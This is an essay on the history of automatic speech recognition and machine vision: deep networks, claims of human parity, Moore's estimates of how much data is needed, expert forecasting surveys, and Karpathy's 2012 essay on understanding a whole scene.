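Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton presented the first results at a workshop in December 2009, in *Deep Belief Networks for Phone Recognition*. They used TIMIT, a small collection with about three hours of training sentences read aloud, and scored individual speech sounds instead of words. Their error rate was 23.0 percent, compared with 24.4 for the best earlier result. They later reduced it to 20.7 percent, partly by giving the network the energies in the frequency bands directly, without the step that condenses them to about 13 numbers. Engineers had designed that step to suit Gaussian mixtures.

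A gain of a point or two on three hours of read speech was unlikely to persuade anyone who worked on telephone calls. Dahl then interned at Microsoft, where he helped apply the method to spoken web searches. In August 2011, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu) reported results on conversational speech, which earlier systems had handled poorly. On one set of telephone calls, the WER fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, a reduction of about a third.

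Their network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 outputs, one for each merged state. With 429 inputs (11 slices of 39 numbers), it had about 45 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 61 million a year later. It trained on 309 hours of calls, or about 111 million labelled slices at 100 per second, although neighbouring slices overlap and are very similar.

In the 2012 paper, Hinton and colleagues brought together results from four groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

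| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with Gaussian mixtures (percent) | Error with a deep network (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, first test set | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Telephone calls, second test set | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Spoken web searches on Bing (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0, with far more training speech | 12.3 |

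The network removed about a third of the errors on telephone calls but only about 7 percent on broadcast news. IBM's older broadcast system already adapted to each speaker in elaborate ways, which left less room for improvement. The network still got nearly half of the words in YouTube videos wrong, down from more than half.

The telephone results also weaken Fortner's claim that more data made no difference. An older type of system trained on about 2,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 18.6 percent on the first test set, almost the same as the network trained on 309 hours. The older system also went over each call several times and adapted to the speakers, so the extra hours don't account for the whole improvement over 27.4 percent. Still, the old approach could improve with much more data and processing.

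Fortner's essay was therefore right that progress on recognizing conversations had been slow, but wrong about what would speed it up. Fifteen months later, Seide and colleagues had cut errors by a third by changing the part of the system that models sounds, as Lippmann had recommended, without adding any new information about grammar or meaning.

### What AlexNet had to do with it

All but the last of these publications came out before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in autumn 2012. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) cite speech recognition in arguing that the deep learning era began around 2010. An appendix mentions a 2009 workshop on deep learning for speech, organised by Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton, and the paper by the four groups. They conclude that deep learning became the dominant view in speech recognition between 2009 and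 early 2012.

"Dominant" may be too strong, because the four groups were describing a method they had adopted themselves, and their joint paper doesn't show what everyone else thought. But the groups included some of the largest employers in the field, and they were already putting the method into products. Google released a version of Android with a neural network for speech in the summer of 2012. Huang and colleagues also date the change to about 2010, two years before AlexNet, so AlexNet can't have caused it.

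Hinton worked on the breakthroughs in both speech and vision, and both depended on backpropagation, graphics cards and large labelled datasets. The first successful speech networks were fully connected, used smooth units such as the sigmoid, and mostly relied on pre-training, whereas AlexNet was convolutional, used rectified units and started from random weights. Speech researchers soon borrowed from vision. In 2013 Dahl, Tara Sainath and Hinton showed that rectified units and dropout also helped with speech, and by 2016 Microsoft's best recogniser included convolutional networks modelled on two successors of AlexNet.

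### Claims of human parity

Huang and colleagues wrote in January 2014 that recognizing speech as well as people do in everyday situations was a goal for the next 40 years. In October 2016, a Microsoft team led by Wayne Xiong announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that it had matched people on telephone calls. The scores below are all for the Switchboard part of a test that NIST put together in 2000.

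| Year | System | WER (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | 23.6 |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep network, 309 hours | 16.1 |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0 |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8 |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5 |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1 |

To measure human performance, Microsoft sent the same calls to professional transcribers, with a second person checking the work of the first. Their WER was 5.9 percent. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, their WER was 11.3 percent and the machine's was 11.0.

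Five months later, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, George Saon and colleagues at IBM disputed the human figures. They had three professionals transcribe the calls and then had each transcript checked. The best of the three had a WER of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. IBM's own system did worse on both, at 5.5 and 10.3 percent. In August 2017 Microsoft matched IBM's human score of 5.1 percent on Switchboard, but the gap on CallHome remained.

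So whether machines matched people depended on how carefully the people transcribed, much as the human score on ImageNet depended on how long one person had practised. Lippmann had earlier put the human error rate on Switchboard at 4 percent, though for different calls.

The test also favoured the machines because, as Saon and colleagues noted, 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers also appeared in the training recordings, some in several calls. This may be one reason the machines did so much worse on CallHome. Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo of Microsoft found that people and machines mostly got the same short words wrong, but that the machine tended to confuse "uh-huh", which signals agreement, with the "uh" of hesitation. People seldom made this mistake, which can reverse the meaning of a reply.

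The achievement was narrow, and a specialised system's score on one collection was a poor guide to how a general system would do. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a network trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web but not specially prepared for Switchboard. It was much more reliable than earlier systems on unfamiliar recordings, yet its WER was 13.8 percent on Switchboard and 17.6 percent on CallHome. Some of the gap between Whisper's scores and those of specialised systems comes from transcription conventions, such as whether to write down every hesitation.

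Even with these reservations, machines came close to human accuracy on conversations between strangers about 24 years after Levinson's colloquium, without working out what the speakers meant. His forecast of 40 to 50 years was too pessimistic for that task, but it is harder to score for human-level recognition "everywhere", which is what he predicted. His opponents were closer to the truth about the structure of such systems. The recognisers of 2016 and 2017 still used HMM states and counts of word sequences, with neural networks added at almost every stage.

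The same systems are the best counterexample to Pierce's claim about the general typewriter. They had no intelligence comparable to a native speaker's, although their neural language models had learned far more about which words go together than Pierce probably thought a machine could learn without understanding the words.

### Accents, noise and rarer languages

Many newer recognisers have dropped the HMM. A single network converts sound to text, so engineers no longer supply a pronunciation dictionary or a list of states. Some also contain a large language model, which supplies the knowledge of language that Pierce thought necessary, without anyone having to write it as rules.

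In July 2025 Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led Hugging Face's public ranking of English speech recognisers, with an average word error rate of 5.6 percent over eight test sets.

| Test set | WER of Canary-Qwen (percent) |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 1.6 |
| Public lectures (TED talks) | 2.7 |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 3.1 |
| European Parliament speeches | 5.7 |
| Recorded meetings | 10.2 |
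| Company earnings calls, with many accents | 10.5 |

The best systems of 2026 have probably improved on these figures. The spread is more informative than the average because the same system made more than six times as many errors on meetings as on clear audiobooks.

**Accents** account for some of this. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average WER was 19 percent for white speakers and 35 percent for Black speakers. The gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, so the cause lay mainly in how the systems modelled sounds rather than in unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary. In 2023 researchers in Edinburgh recorded English conversations between people with accents from around the world. The best recogniser they tried had a WER of 19.7 percent on these conversations and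 2.7 percent on American audiobooks, although casual conversation is harder to recognise than reading aloud in any accent.

Noise still causes errors, especially when several people talk at once or sit far from the microphone. Newer systems can also invent phrases, which older ones rarely did. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken, often where the speaker had paused for a long time. Such an error barely changes the word error rate, but it could do serious harm in a medical record.

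**Rarer languages** lack recordings for training. OpenAI's researchers found that Whisper's WER in a language roughly halved with every sixteenfold increase in training speech. For some languages with little data, including Amharic and Burmese, WER exceeded 100 percent. In November 2025 Meta released a system for more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. It got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of the languages, but did worse in more than 300 others. The share of wrong words would be considerably higher, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong.

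## What speech researchers forecast, 1997 to 2021

Pierce, Levinson and Fortner each gave a personal view, but two other records show in numbers what specialists in speech recognition expected. One is a 2003 calculation of how much training speech a machine would need to match a human listener. The other is a series of five surveys in which researchers at the same workshop gave dates for a list of possible developments.

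### Seventy lifetimes of listening

Around 2000, speech researchers often said "There's no data like more data", because recognisers nearly always improved with more training speech. Training sets were growing from 50 to 500 to 5,000 hours. In 2003 Roger Moore asked in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* how much speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener.

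Moore, who worked for a British company called 20/20 Speech, started from published results for broadcast news. One recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 26.4 percent after training on 8 hours of speech and 21.0 percent after 140 hours. On a graph with the logarithm of the hours along the bottom, these two results and three in between lie almost on a straight line. The hours grew by a factor of 17.5, which is 1.24 tenfold steps, so each tenfold increase lowered the WER by

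5.4 / 1.24 ≈ 4.3 points

Removing the other 21 points would take 21 / 4.34 ≈ 4.8 more tenfold increases, for a total of nearly 10 million hours. The same experiment with filtered transcripts gave about 3 million hours, and a later set of experiments gave 600,000 to 800,000.

The line in those later experiments was not really straight. With human-transcribed training speech, WER fell from 53.1 to 33.3 percent between 0.2 hours and one hour, a rate of 28 points per tenfold increase in data. Between 33 and 123 hours, it fell only from 20.7 to 18.0 percent, a rate of less than 5 points. Extending a line through only the last three results gives zero error at about 800,000 hours, so Moore presumably set the earlier ones aside.

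Moore also needed to know how much speech a person hears, but found little published on it. One study suggested that adults talk to a baby for about 20 minutes a day, or 120 hours in the first year. Recordings of 42 American families suggested about 800 hours a year at the age of two or three, although children of professional parents heard more than three times as many words per hour as children in families on welfare. For adults, Moore assumed two hours a day of listening in conversation and 3.7 hours of radio and television, or about 2,000 hours a year. By these admittedly crude figures, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an eighty-year-old 150,000. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a compatible estimate of 700 to 4,000 hours of speech addressed to a child by the age of four, depending on the community.

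According to Moore's lines, a recogniser trained on as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard would still get between 10 and 20 percent of words wrong. To approach zero errors, it would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. Moore called this "a fantastic amount of speech" and concluded that using more and more data was not a satisfactory way to reach human-level performance. The field, in Moore's view, needed "a change in approach that would alter the slope", meaning a method that got more out of existing recordings.

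### A stronger claim in 2007

*Reaching over the gap* (Scharenborg, 2007), a review of research on human and machine listening, describes the performance of speech recognisers as "asymptoting to a level that falls short of human performance" and predicts that more training data would not bring them even close to human level. A later passage treats it as a fact that more data will not improve recognition.

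Scharenborg cited Moore's work in support, but Moore's graphs don't level off. At the end of the measured range, each tenfold increase in speech still lowered the error rate by four or five points. Moore argued that the amount of speech needed seemed absurdly large, whereas Scharenborg wrote as if no amount would be enough.

Like Moore, Scharenborg wanted a new approach, and looked for one in the study of human hearing. For example, the standard measurements of sound discard phase information, and people understand speech less well without it. Some groups were trying to replace hidden Markov models (HMMs) with a search through stored examples, which resembles one theory of how people recognise words. Others had tried using better data instead of more data. They trained a recogniser on adults talking to infants, because adults pronounce vowels more distinctly in that setting, but it did worse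 on speech between adults.

### Why the error rate does not follow a straight line

A straight-line forecast of error rates that crosses zero must eventually fail, because an error rate can't be negative. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a report on a deep network from the Chinese company Baidu, gave a word error rate of 29.2 percent with 120 hours of training speech and 13.8 percent with 1,200. A straight line through these two results, with hours on a logarithmic scale, gives −1.6 percent at 12,000 hours, but the measured rate was 8.5 percent.

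The line assumes that every tenfold increase removes the same number of points, however few errors remain. Going from 26 to 22 percent means correcting about one error in seven, while going from 4 percent to zero means correcting all of them, including words that the speaker mumbled. A more realistic formula is

E(N) = a × N^(−b) + c

where E is the error rate, N the amount of training data and c a floor that no amount of data can lower. Well above the floor, each tenfold increase multiplies the error by 10^(−b), so it removes a constant share of the errors that are left. This is called a power law.

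Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found power laws relating error to the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They describe a typical learning curve in three stages. With very little data, a network can only guess. With more data, its error falls as a power law, and finally it approaches a floor, because some recordings are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. They had seen this floor only in toy problems, not in any of their real tasks.

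Moore's results could not have shown which formula was right. The table extends both curves from the same two measurements, taking c as zero.

| Hours of training speech | Measured WER (percent) | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 17 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| 28 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| 76 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| 140 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 10,000 | | 12.9 | 14.9 |
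| 10 million | | −0.1 | 8.6 |

The two curves differ by less than 0.2 points within the measured range, but by almost nine at 10 million hours. The better formula gives a worse outlook for the recognisers of 2003, which would still have got more than 8 percent of words wrong even after 70 lifetimes of speech.

The estimate also depends on the target error rate. Moore asked about matching a human listener, and Lippmann had put human listeners' error rate on telephone calls at 4 percent. Moore's own straight line reaches 4 percent at about 1.1 million hours, or roughly eight lifetimes instead of almost 70.

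Researchers can also overestimate the lowest achievable error rate. On clean recordings of audiobooks, Baidu's network had a WER of 5.3 percent, compared with 5.8 for paid online workers. The *Deep Speech 2* team suspected that there was "little room" for a general-purpose system to improve on clean read speech without adapting to the material. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that the best WER on the same recordings fell to 1.4 percent within seven years. The system that achieved this had trained on audiobooks from the same collection, which arguably counts as the adaptation that the Baidu team had excluded. But Radford and colleagues' own system, Whisper, reached 2.5 percent without training on that collection. The prediction was therefore too pessimistic even with its condition, and the workers' score was a poor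 guide to how low the WER could go.

### Did the slope change?

The recogniser in Moore's example made about 17 percent fewer errors with each tenfold increase in training speech. Baidu's network made 53 percent fewer when its training speech grew from 120 to 1,200 hours, and 39 percent fewer again when it grew to 12,000. The two systems transcribed different kinds of speech and covered different ranges of hours, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that deep networks gained more from additional data, as Moore had hoped some new method would. The change would be hard to see on a graph like Moore's, because the second tenfold increase lowered Baidu's error rate by 5.3 percentage points, not much more than the 4.3 in Moore's 2003 example. Those 5.3 points were a larger share of the errors because Baidu's network started that step at an error rate of only 13.8 percent.

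Hestness and colleagues compared two quite different speech networks and found the same exponent for both, b ≈ 0.30, so the share of wrong characters halves with each tenfold increase in data. In all four fields they studied, better designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. The researchers had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

Baidu's experiments also show how a researcher could wrongly conclude that more data had stopped helping. A small version of its network, with 1.7 million adjustable numbers, stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech. A version with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours, and one with 87 million followed the power law for much longer. A researcher who had only the small network might have blamed the data when the error rate leveled off, much as vision researchers did with their template detectors.

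### How much speech the later systems used

The Microsoft and IBM systems that came close to human accuracy on telephone calls had trained on only a few thousand hours of speech. Switchboard contains about 300 hours and Fisher, a similar collection, about 2,000. Together they contain less than a quarter of the speech that Moore's ten-year-old has heard. For this one kind of speech, a new method removed the need to train on lifetimes of speech.

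Recognisers that work on almost any recording have needed far more. The 680,000 hours behind the first version of Whisper equal about four and a half lifetimes by Moore's measure. Of those hours, 117,000 were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 were foreign speech with English translations. Radford and colleagues used transcripts that were already online. Many came from other recognisers, and Whisper would have learned their mistakes. The team therefore wrote filters to remove transcripts that were probably machine-made, such as those entirely in capitals or without a comma.

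Whisper's developers trained a medium-sized version of the model on parts of its training data to measure how much the amount of data contributed to performance. The English figures are averages over 12 test sets, and those for other languages come from a separate multilingual test.

| Hours of training audio | English WER (percent) | WER in other languages (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
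| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The last step multiplied the data by more than twelve and lowered the English error by one point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from so much audio, or that the gains from more speech may have been running out as Whisper approached human accuracy. Scharenborg's description of a flattening curve fits these English figures better than the 2003 ones, but the curve flattened much closer to human performance.

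A later version, large-v3, was trained on 5 million hours of audio, or 33 lifetimes. According to OpenAI's *Whisper* documentation, 1 million hours came with transcripts from the web, and the previous version of Whisper transcribed the other 4 million. Large-v3 made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors than the previous version across a wide range of languages.

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared Whisper large-v3 with native British English listeners. Both transcribed sentences in pub noise or a steady hiss with the frequencies of speech, at several volumes, and some of the speakers wore face masks. The sentences gave few clues to the next word, so knowing the topic could not help much. The listeners did better than a smaller Whisper model and wav2vec 2.0, a Meta network trained on 960 hours of speech. But large-v3 beat the listeners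 in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about equal.

People and Whisper made different kinds of errors. The University of Zurich's news article on the experiment, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, explains that people who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, while Whisper tended to fill the gap with something grammatical but wrong. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* found a similar pattern in an experiment with Arabic speech in noise. Sighted listeners with normal hearing left out 19 percent of words and added 6 percent, while Whisper left out 7 percent and added 19 percent. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) also found that Whisper was at least as accurate as listeners, but its answers were quite different from theirs when the noise was loud.

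Chodroff told UZH News that people reach this level of skill in "just a handful of years", whereas Whisper large-v3 was trained on the equivalent of more than 500 years of nonstop speech. Moore was right that machines of the kind that now match listeners on varied speech have needed far more of it than a person hears, although a child, unlike Whisper, also sees what people are talking about.

Moore's forecast about the methods of 2003 also stands as far as anyone can tell, since nobody trained those recognisers on millions of hours of speech, and the forecast explicitly allowed for a new method. Moore also advised getting more out of existing recordings, which Seide and colleagues did with their deep network in 2011. But Moore was wrong to conclude from the huge quantities that collecting data was a dead end. Such quantities became practical once the web supplied transcripts and one recogniser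 could label speech to train the next. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of training on about 40 million hours of machine-labelled speech, four times Moore's highest figure. Other developers use much less. IBM's *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) reports about 60,000 hours of public and synthetic English speech, with additional training from a language model.

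### Five surveys at one workshop

Every six years from 1997, Moore also surveyed people attending the Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding workshop, run by the engineering society IEEE. He gave them a list of statements about the future and asked them for the year in which they expected each to come true, or "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) brings together the results of all five surveys. The first columns of the table cover the twelve statements that appeared in every survey.

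| Survey | Respondents | Median year | "Never" (percent) | Machines match the average human transcriber | Most recognisers have abandoned HMMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 17 | 2020 | |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 22 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 28 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 17 | 2030 | 2025 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 2 | 2030 | 2025 |

The years in the last two columns are also medians. An answer of "never" counts as later than any date, so a median of 2040 means about half of all respondents expected the change by then.

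When speech researchers were surveyed in 1997, their typical answer was 13 years ahead. This rose to 17 years in the 2003 survey and 19 in the 2009 survey. After the third survey, Moore (2011) wrote in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future seemed "generally no nearer than it has been in the past".

Overall, the forecasts were most pessimistic in 2009. The Toronto group presented its first speech results with deep networks that December. By the next survey, the typical answer had dropped to ten years ahead. Moore and Marxer's earlier *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, from 2016, suggested that the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing influence of deep learning were reasons for the new confidence.

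The 2009 survey found no correlation between how optimistic respondents were and how long they had worked in the field, so veteran researchers don't seem to explain that year's pessimism.

The 1997 answers were surprisingly negative, and after a lively discussion of how funding agencies might react, the workshop participants agreed to keep them out of the open literature. Moore published them in 2005, together with the answers from 2003. The participants' worry about losing funding makes their 1997 answers more likely to be sincere, since people who wanted to impress funders would have given earlier dates.

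### Small samples and loose wording

Only 21 people answered in 2021, so one person accounts for almost five percentage points. If 13 percent of all speech researchers still thought machines would never match a transcriber, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The respondents also chose whether to take part, and they were different people each time. The change between 2009 and 2015 is better evidence. The share who said machines would never match the average transcriber fell from 19 percent of 127 people (about 24) to 4 percent of 61 (two or three).

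Two of the twelve statements make the respondents seem more pessimistic than they were. One was that there would be no more need for speech research. The other was that hoarseness from talking all the time would be a leading cause of absence from work and people would buy keyboards as an alternative. In each of the first four surveys, more than half of the respondents answered "never" to both. Without these two statements, the average share of "never" answers is much lower, at 8, 13, 17, 8 and less than 1 percent for the five surveys, but it still peaks in 2009.

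Some respondents did not take the surveys seriously. In 2009 one gave the year 5000 for when machines would match a human transcriber, and in 2003 one gave the year 10000 for when speech research would become unnecessary. Such answers hardly affect the medians. Many other respondents picked round numbers, especially 2050, so a difference of a few years between two surveys may mean little.

The wording also makes the answers hard to score, because the statement about the "average (individual) human transcriber" doesn't name a kind of speech, a language or an error rate. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings. The human services' error rates were only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's, and the error rate of a service in which people worked with software was 1.15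 points lower. For clear English speech, then, the 1997 survey's median of 2020 was close, and the 2009 survey's median of 2035 was too late by a decade or more.

By a stricter standard, one could still argue that machines have not matched human transcribers. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a WER of 5.1 percent for its automatic transcripts of American radio, about twice the 2.6 percent between two human transcribers. The human comparison used only 100 of the 600 clips, and two people following the same instructions tend to agree on style, which lowers the WER between them.

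Forecasts about products were often too optimistic, especially the early ones. In 1997 the median respondent expected most new personal computers to have dictation by 2000, and expected voice recognition in homes and booking flights by talking to a machine on the telephone to be common by 2007. Smart speakers brought voice recognition into many homes, but years after 2007. People turned to websites to book flights, and in 2015, when recognisers were much better, 41 percent of respondents thought automatic booking by voice would never become the norm. A forecast about a product can fail because people found something more convenient, so it is weak evidence of whether experts underestimated the technology.

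### The end of the hidden Markov model

The forecasts about HMMs are easier to judge because they concern how engineers build recognisers. In 2003, 41 percent of respondents thought that most systems would never completely abandon HMMs. By 2009 that share had fallen to 29 percent, and the median predicted date had moved from 2040 to 2033. Respondents were therefore most pessimistic about HMMs in 2003, although their overall pessimism peaked in 2009. Opinions about n-grams, the counts of word sequences, changed in much the same way. The share who answered "never" fell from 47 percent in 2003 to 35 percent in 2009 and 9 percent in 2015.

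The first successful deep networks for speech kept the HMM, so their success did not immediately prove any forecaster wrong. The break from the HMM came with single networks such as Whisper. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) treats separate models of sound, pronunciation and language as the traditional design. It puts the average WER of the best current systems at about 4.4 percent, compared with 20 to 30 percent in 2005.

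In both of the last two surveys, the median date by which "the majority" of recognisers would have stopped using HMMs was 2025. Whether that forecast was right depends on which systems one counts. Older systems may well survive in call centres and cars, but the leading systems had clearly stopped using HMMs by then, eight years before the median date from 2009 and 15 years before the one from 2003. The respondents of 2003 and 2009 had spent their careers watching alternatives to the HMM lose, and many of them therefore expected its dominance to last indefinitely.

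### Kurzweil's dates

From 2003, the survey also included predictions from two books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil was far more optimistic than the workshop attendees.

| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | Median in 2003 | Median in 2009 | Median in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by speaking | 2009 | 2100 | Never | 2050 |
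| Most routine business takes place with a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2060 | 2070 |
| Intelligent answering machines talk to callers | 2000s | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
| Telephones translate between languages | 2000s | 2030 | 2040 | 2034 |
| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Pocket-sized listening machines for people with impaired hearing are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2026 |

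The four predictions for 2009 or earlier failed. At the end of that year, people still typed most of their text and did most of their routine business without a virtual personality. The prediction for gesture and speech is harder to score, because a generous judge might count touchscreen swipes as gestures. Kurzweil's dates count against the idea that experts in this period were always too cautious and that a bolder forecaster would have done better. The workshop's scepticism about the near future was justified on these questions.

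Both Kurzweil and the researchers surveyed in 2009 may have been wrong about translating telephones. Microsoft introduced Skype Translator, which translated spoken calls between a few languages, in 2014. That was several years after the decade Kurzweil had named, but 26 years before the median date from the 2009 survey. The respondents of 2021 knew about such services but still put the translating telephone at 2034. They evidently had something better in mind than the existing services, and the statement includes no standard for how good the translation has to be.

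## Understanding a whole scene: an essay of October 2012

A program that tells cats from dogs only has to choose the right word for each photograph. On 22 October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote about a photograph that one word can't explain. In it, Barack Obama's trip director is weighing himself, unaware that Obama is behind him with a foot on the scale. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, called the picture funny but also depressing, because the field was "really, really far away" from a computer that could understand it.

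The essay appeared a few weeks after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, but it reflects the outlook of the years before. Karpathy mentioned ImageNet only as an example of a narrow test, along with PASCAL VOC, and did not mention the winning network. AlexNet would have done little to address his complaint, because it assigned labels from a fixed list. For this photograph, it could have produced at most something like "suit" or "weighing machine".

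### What the joke requires

Karpathy listed what a viewer works out in about half a second:

- The people are in a hallway, and some of them are reflections in three mirrors.
- One of them is Obama, although his face covers only a few pixels.
- Another man is standing on a scale. The scale is barely visible, but his posture gives it away.
- Obama's foot is resting on the scale. This is a fact about the scene in three dimensions, not about where the shoe appears in the picture.
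- A scale measures the force on it, so this one will show too high a weight.
- The man being weighed doesn't know about the foot, because he can't see it and would hardly feel the push.
- He is about to read the number, and it will confuse him. People are also sensitive about their weight.
- The people in the background are amused because they can see this coming.
- Presidents don't usually play such tricks, which makes it funnier.

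The essay claims that computers were "very, very far" from understanding such a scene, but it gives no date and no test of what would count as understanding.

Karpathy had heard people argue that "all we need is lots more data" from images, video and perhaps text, together with a clever learning algorithm. He thought that many crucial pieces were missing, and that getting the right data in the right form, such as data on how a scale works, would be as much of a problem as drawing the inferences. He concluded that computers "may also need embodiment", meaning a body with which to act in the world. He thought they would need years of structured, continuous experience like a person's, and a way of choosing what to learn that he could "barely even imagine".

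### From captions to networks trained on the web

The first step towards describing whole scenes came in 2014, when several groups built networks that write captions. They typically took a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, removed its last layer, and passed the remaining numbers to a second network that produces a sentence one word at a time. Training maximises the probability of captions that people have written:

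P(sentence | image) = P(w₁ | image) × P(w₂ | w₁, image) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, image) × …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the caption. This resembles the language model in a speech recogniser, except that each word also depends on the picture. Karpathy built one of these systems with Fei-Fei Li and published it in 2015. Karpathy says his doctorate dealt with neural networks for vision, language and the two combined. *From Images to Sentences through Scene Description Graphs* (2015) took a route closer to the essay's list of inferences, putting explicit commonsense reasoning between the image and the sentence.

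A caption is a weak test of understanding. "A group of men in suits standing in a hallway" would be a good caption for the Obama photograph, but it leaves out the joke. Visual question answering, in which a system receives a picture and a question about it, can test understanding more thoroughly because the questioner can ask where the president's foot is. *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (2014) was an early proposal for such tests. But systems could often guess the answer from the question alone. In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues found that, in the most widely used set of these questions, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87 percent of the time.

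During these years many specialists still thought that machines were far from understanding a whole scene. *Helping robots see the big picture* (Bohannon, 2014) describes a researcher recommending, with some irony, a video of a sandwich-making robot as the state of the art in machine vision. The robot drops a slice of bread on the toaster, and the bread bounces off. Giving machines a body had not helped much so far. In 2016 Piekniewski, in *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, ran a 50-layer ImageNet network on videos of streets and corridors and concluded that the field was "barely scratching the surface". Larry Zitnick, who had compared people with programs in 2010, gave a talk in 2017 that appeared as *Computers Still Have a Long Way to Go on Visual Reasoning*.

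CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, changed where the training data came from. It has one network for images and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them. For each group of 32,768 pairs, the program compared every picture's list with every text's list, making more than a billion comparisons. Training raised the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowered that of all the other combinations.

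CLIP labels a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a mountain bike" and choosing the closest. On ImageNet it was about as accurate as a standard 50-layer network, although CLIP had not been trained on any of the contest's labelled images.

Flamingo, a DeepMind system of April 2022, could write sentences, whereas CLIP can only choose between them. In *Flamingo*, a lecture at Yale, Azerbayev (2023) explains that DeepMind joined an image network trained like CLIP to a language model with 70 billion parameters. The developers left both unchanged and trained only new layers between them. The training data included web pages that mix pictures with text and about 1.8 billion captioned images and videos. According to DeepMind's *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model*, nobody had annotated any of this data for machine learning.

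Alayrac and colleagues (2022) report in *Flamingo* that a single model could write captions and answer questions after seeing a few examples of each task, and that it often beat systems trained on thousands of times more task-specific data. It was less impressive at plain labelling. In one test on ImageNet, with 16 labelled examples in the prompt, its first guess was right about 72 percent of the time, compared with 90.9 percent for the best specialised system.

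### Testing models on the same photograph

Karpathy's essay had by then become an informal test. Azerbayev's lecture presented it as a challenge for Flamingo. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Karpathy, who had recently returned to the company, wrote on Twitter that the model had solved the picture. He cautioned that his own post, or something based on it, might have been in the training data.

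This reservation is serious, because a model could explain the picture well by recalling what people had written about it. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* states that the company finished training its model in 2022, using text and images from the internet. The photograph had been online since 2010 with a caption, reproduced by Beale in *Prankster of The United States*, saying that Obama "jokingly puts his toe on the scale" while Nicholson is unaware of it. Karpathy's post then explained the physics and the psychology step by step. Even the setting a model names could come from one of these texts, since the caption puts the group in a locker room and the post puts them in a hallway.

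Success on this photograph is therefore weak evidence, and new articles make it weaker. Eversberg's *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (2024) is one of several later discussions that may be in future models' training data. A better test would edit the picture to put Obama's foot on the floor, then check whether the model still describes a joke. *HumorDB*, by Jain, Feitosa and Kreiman, applies a similar principle, using pairs of images that differ in subtle details and in how funny people found them.

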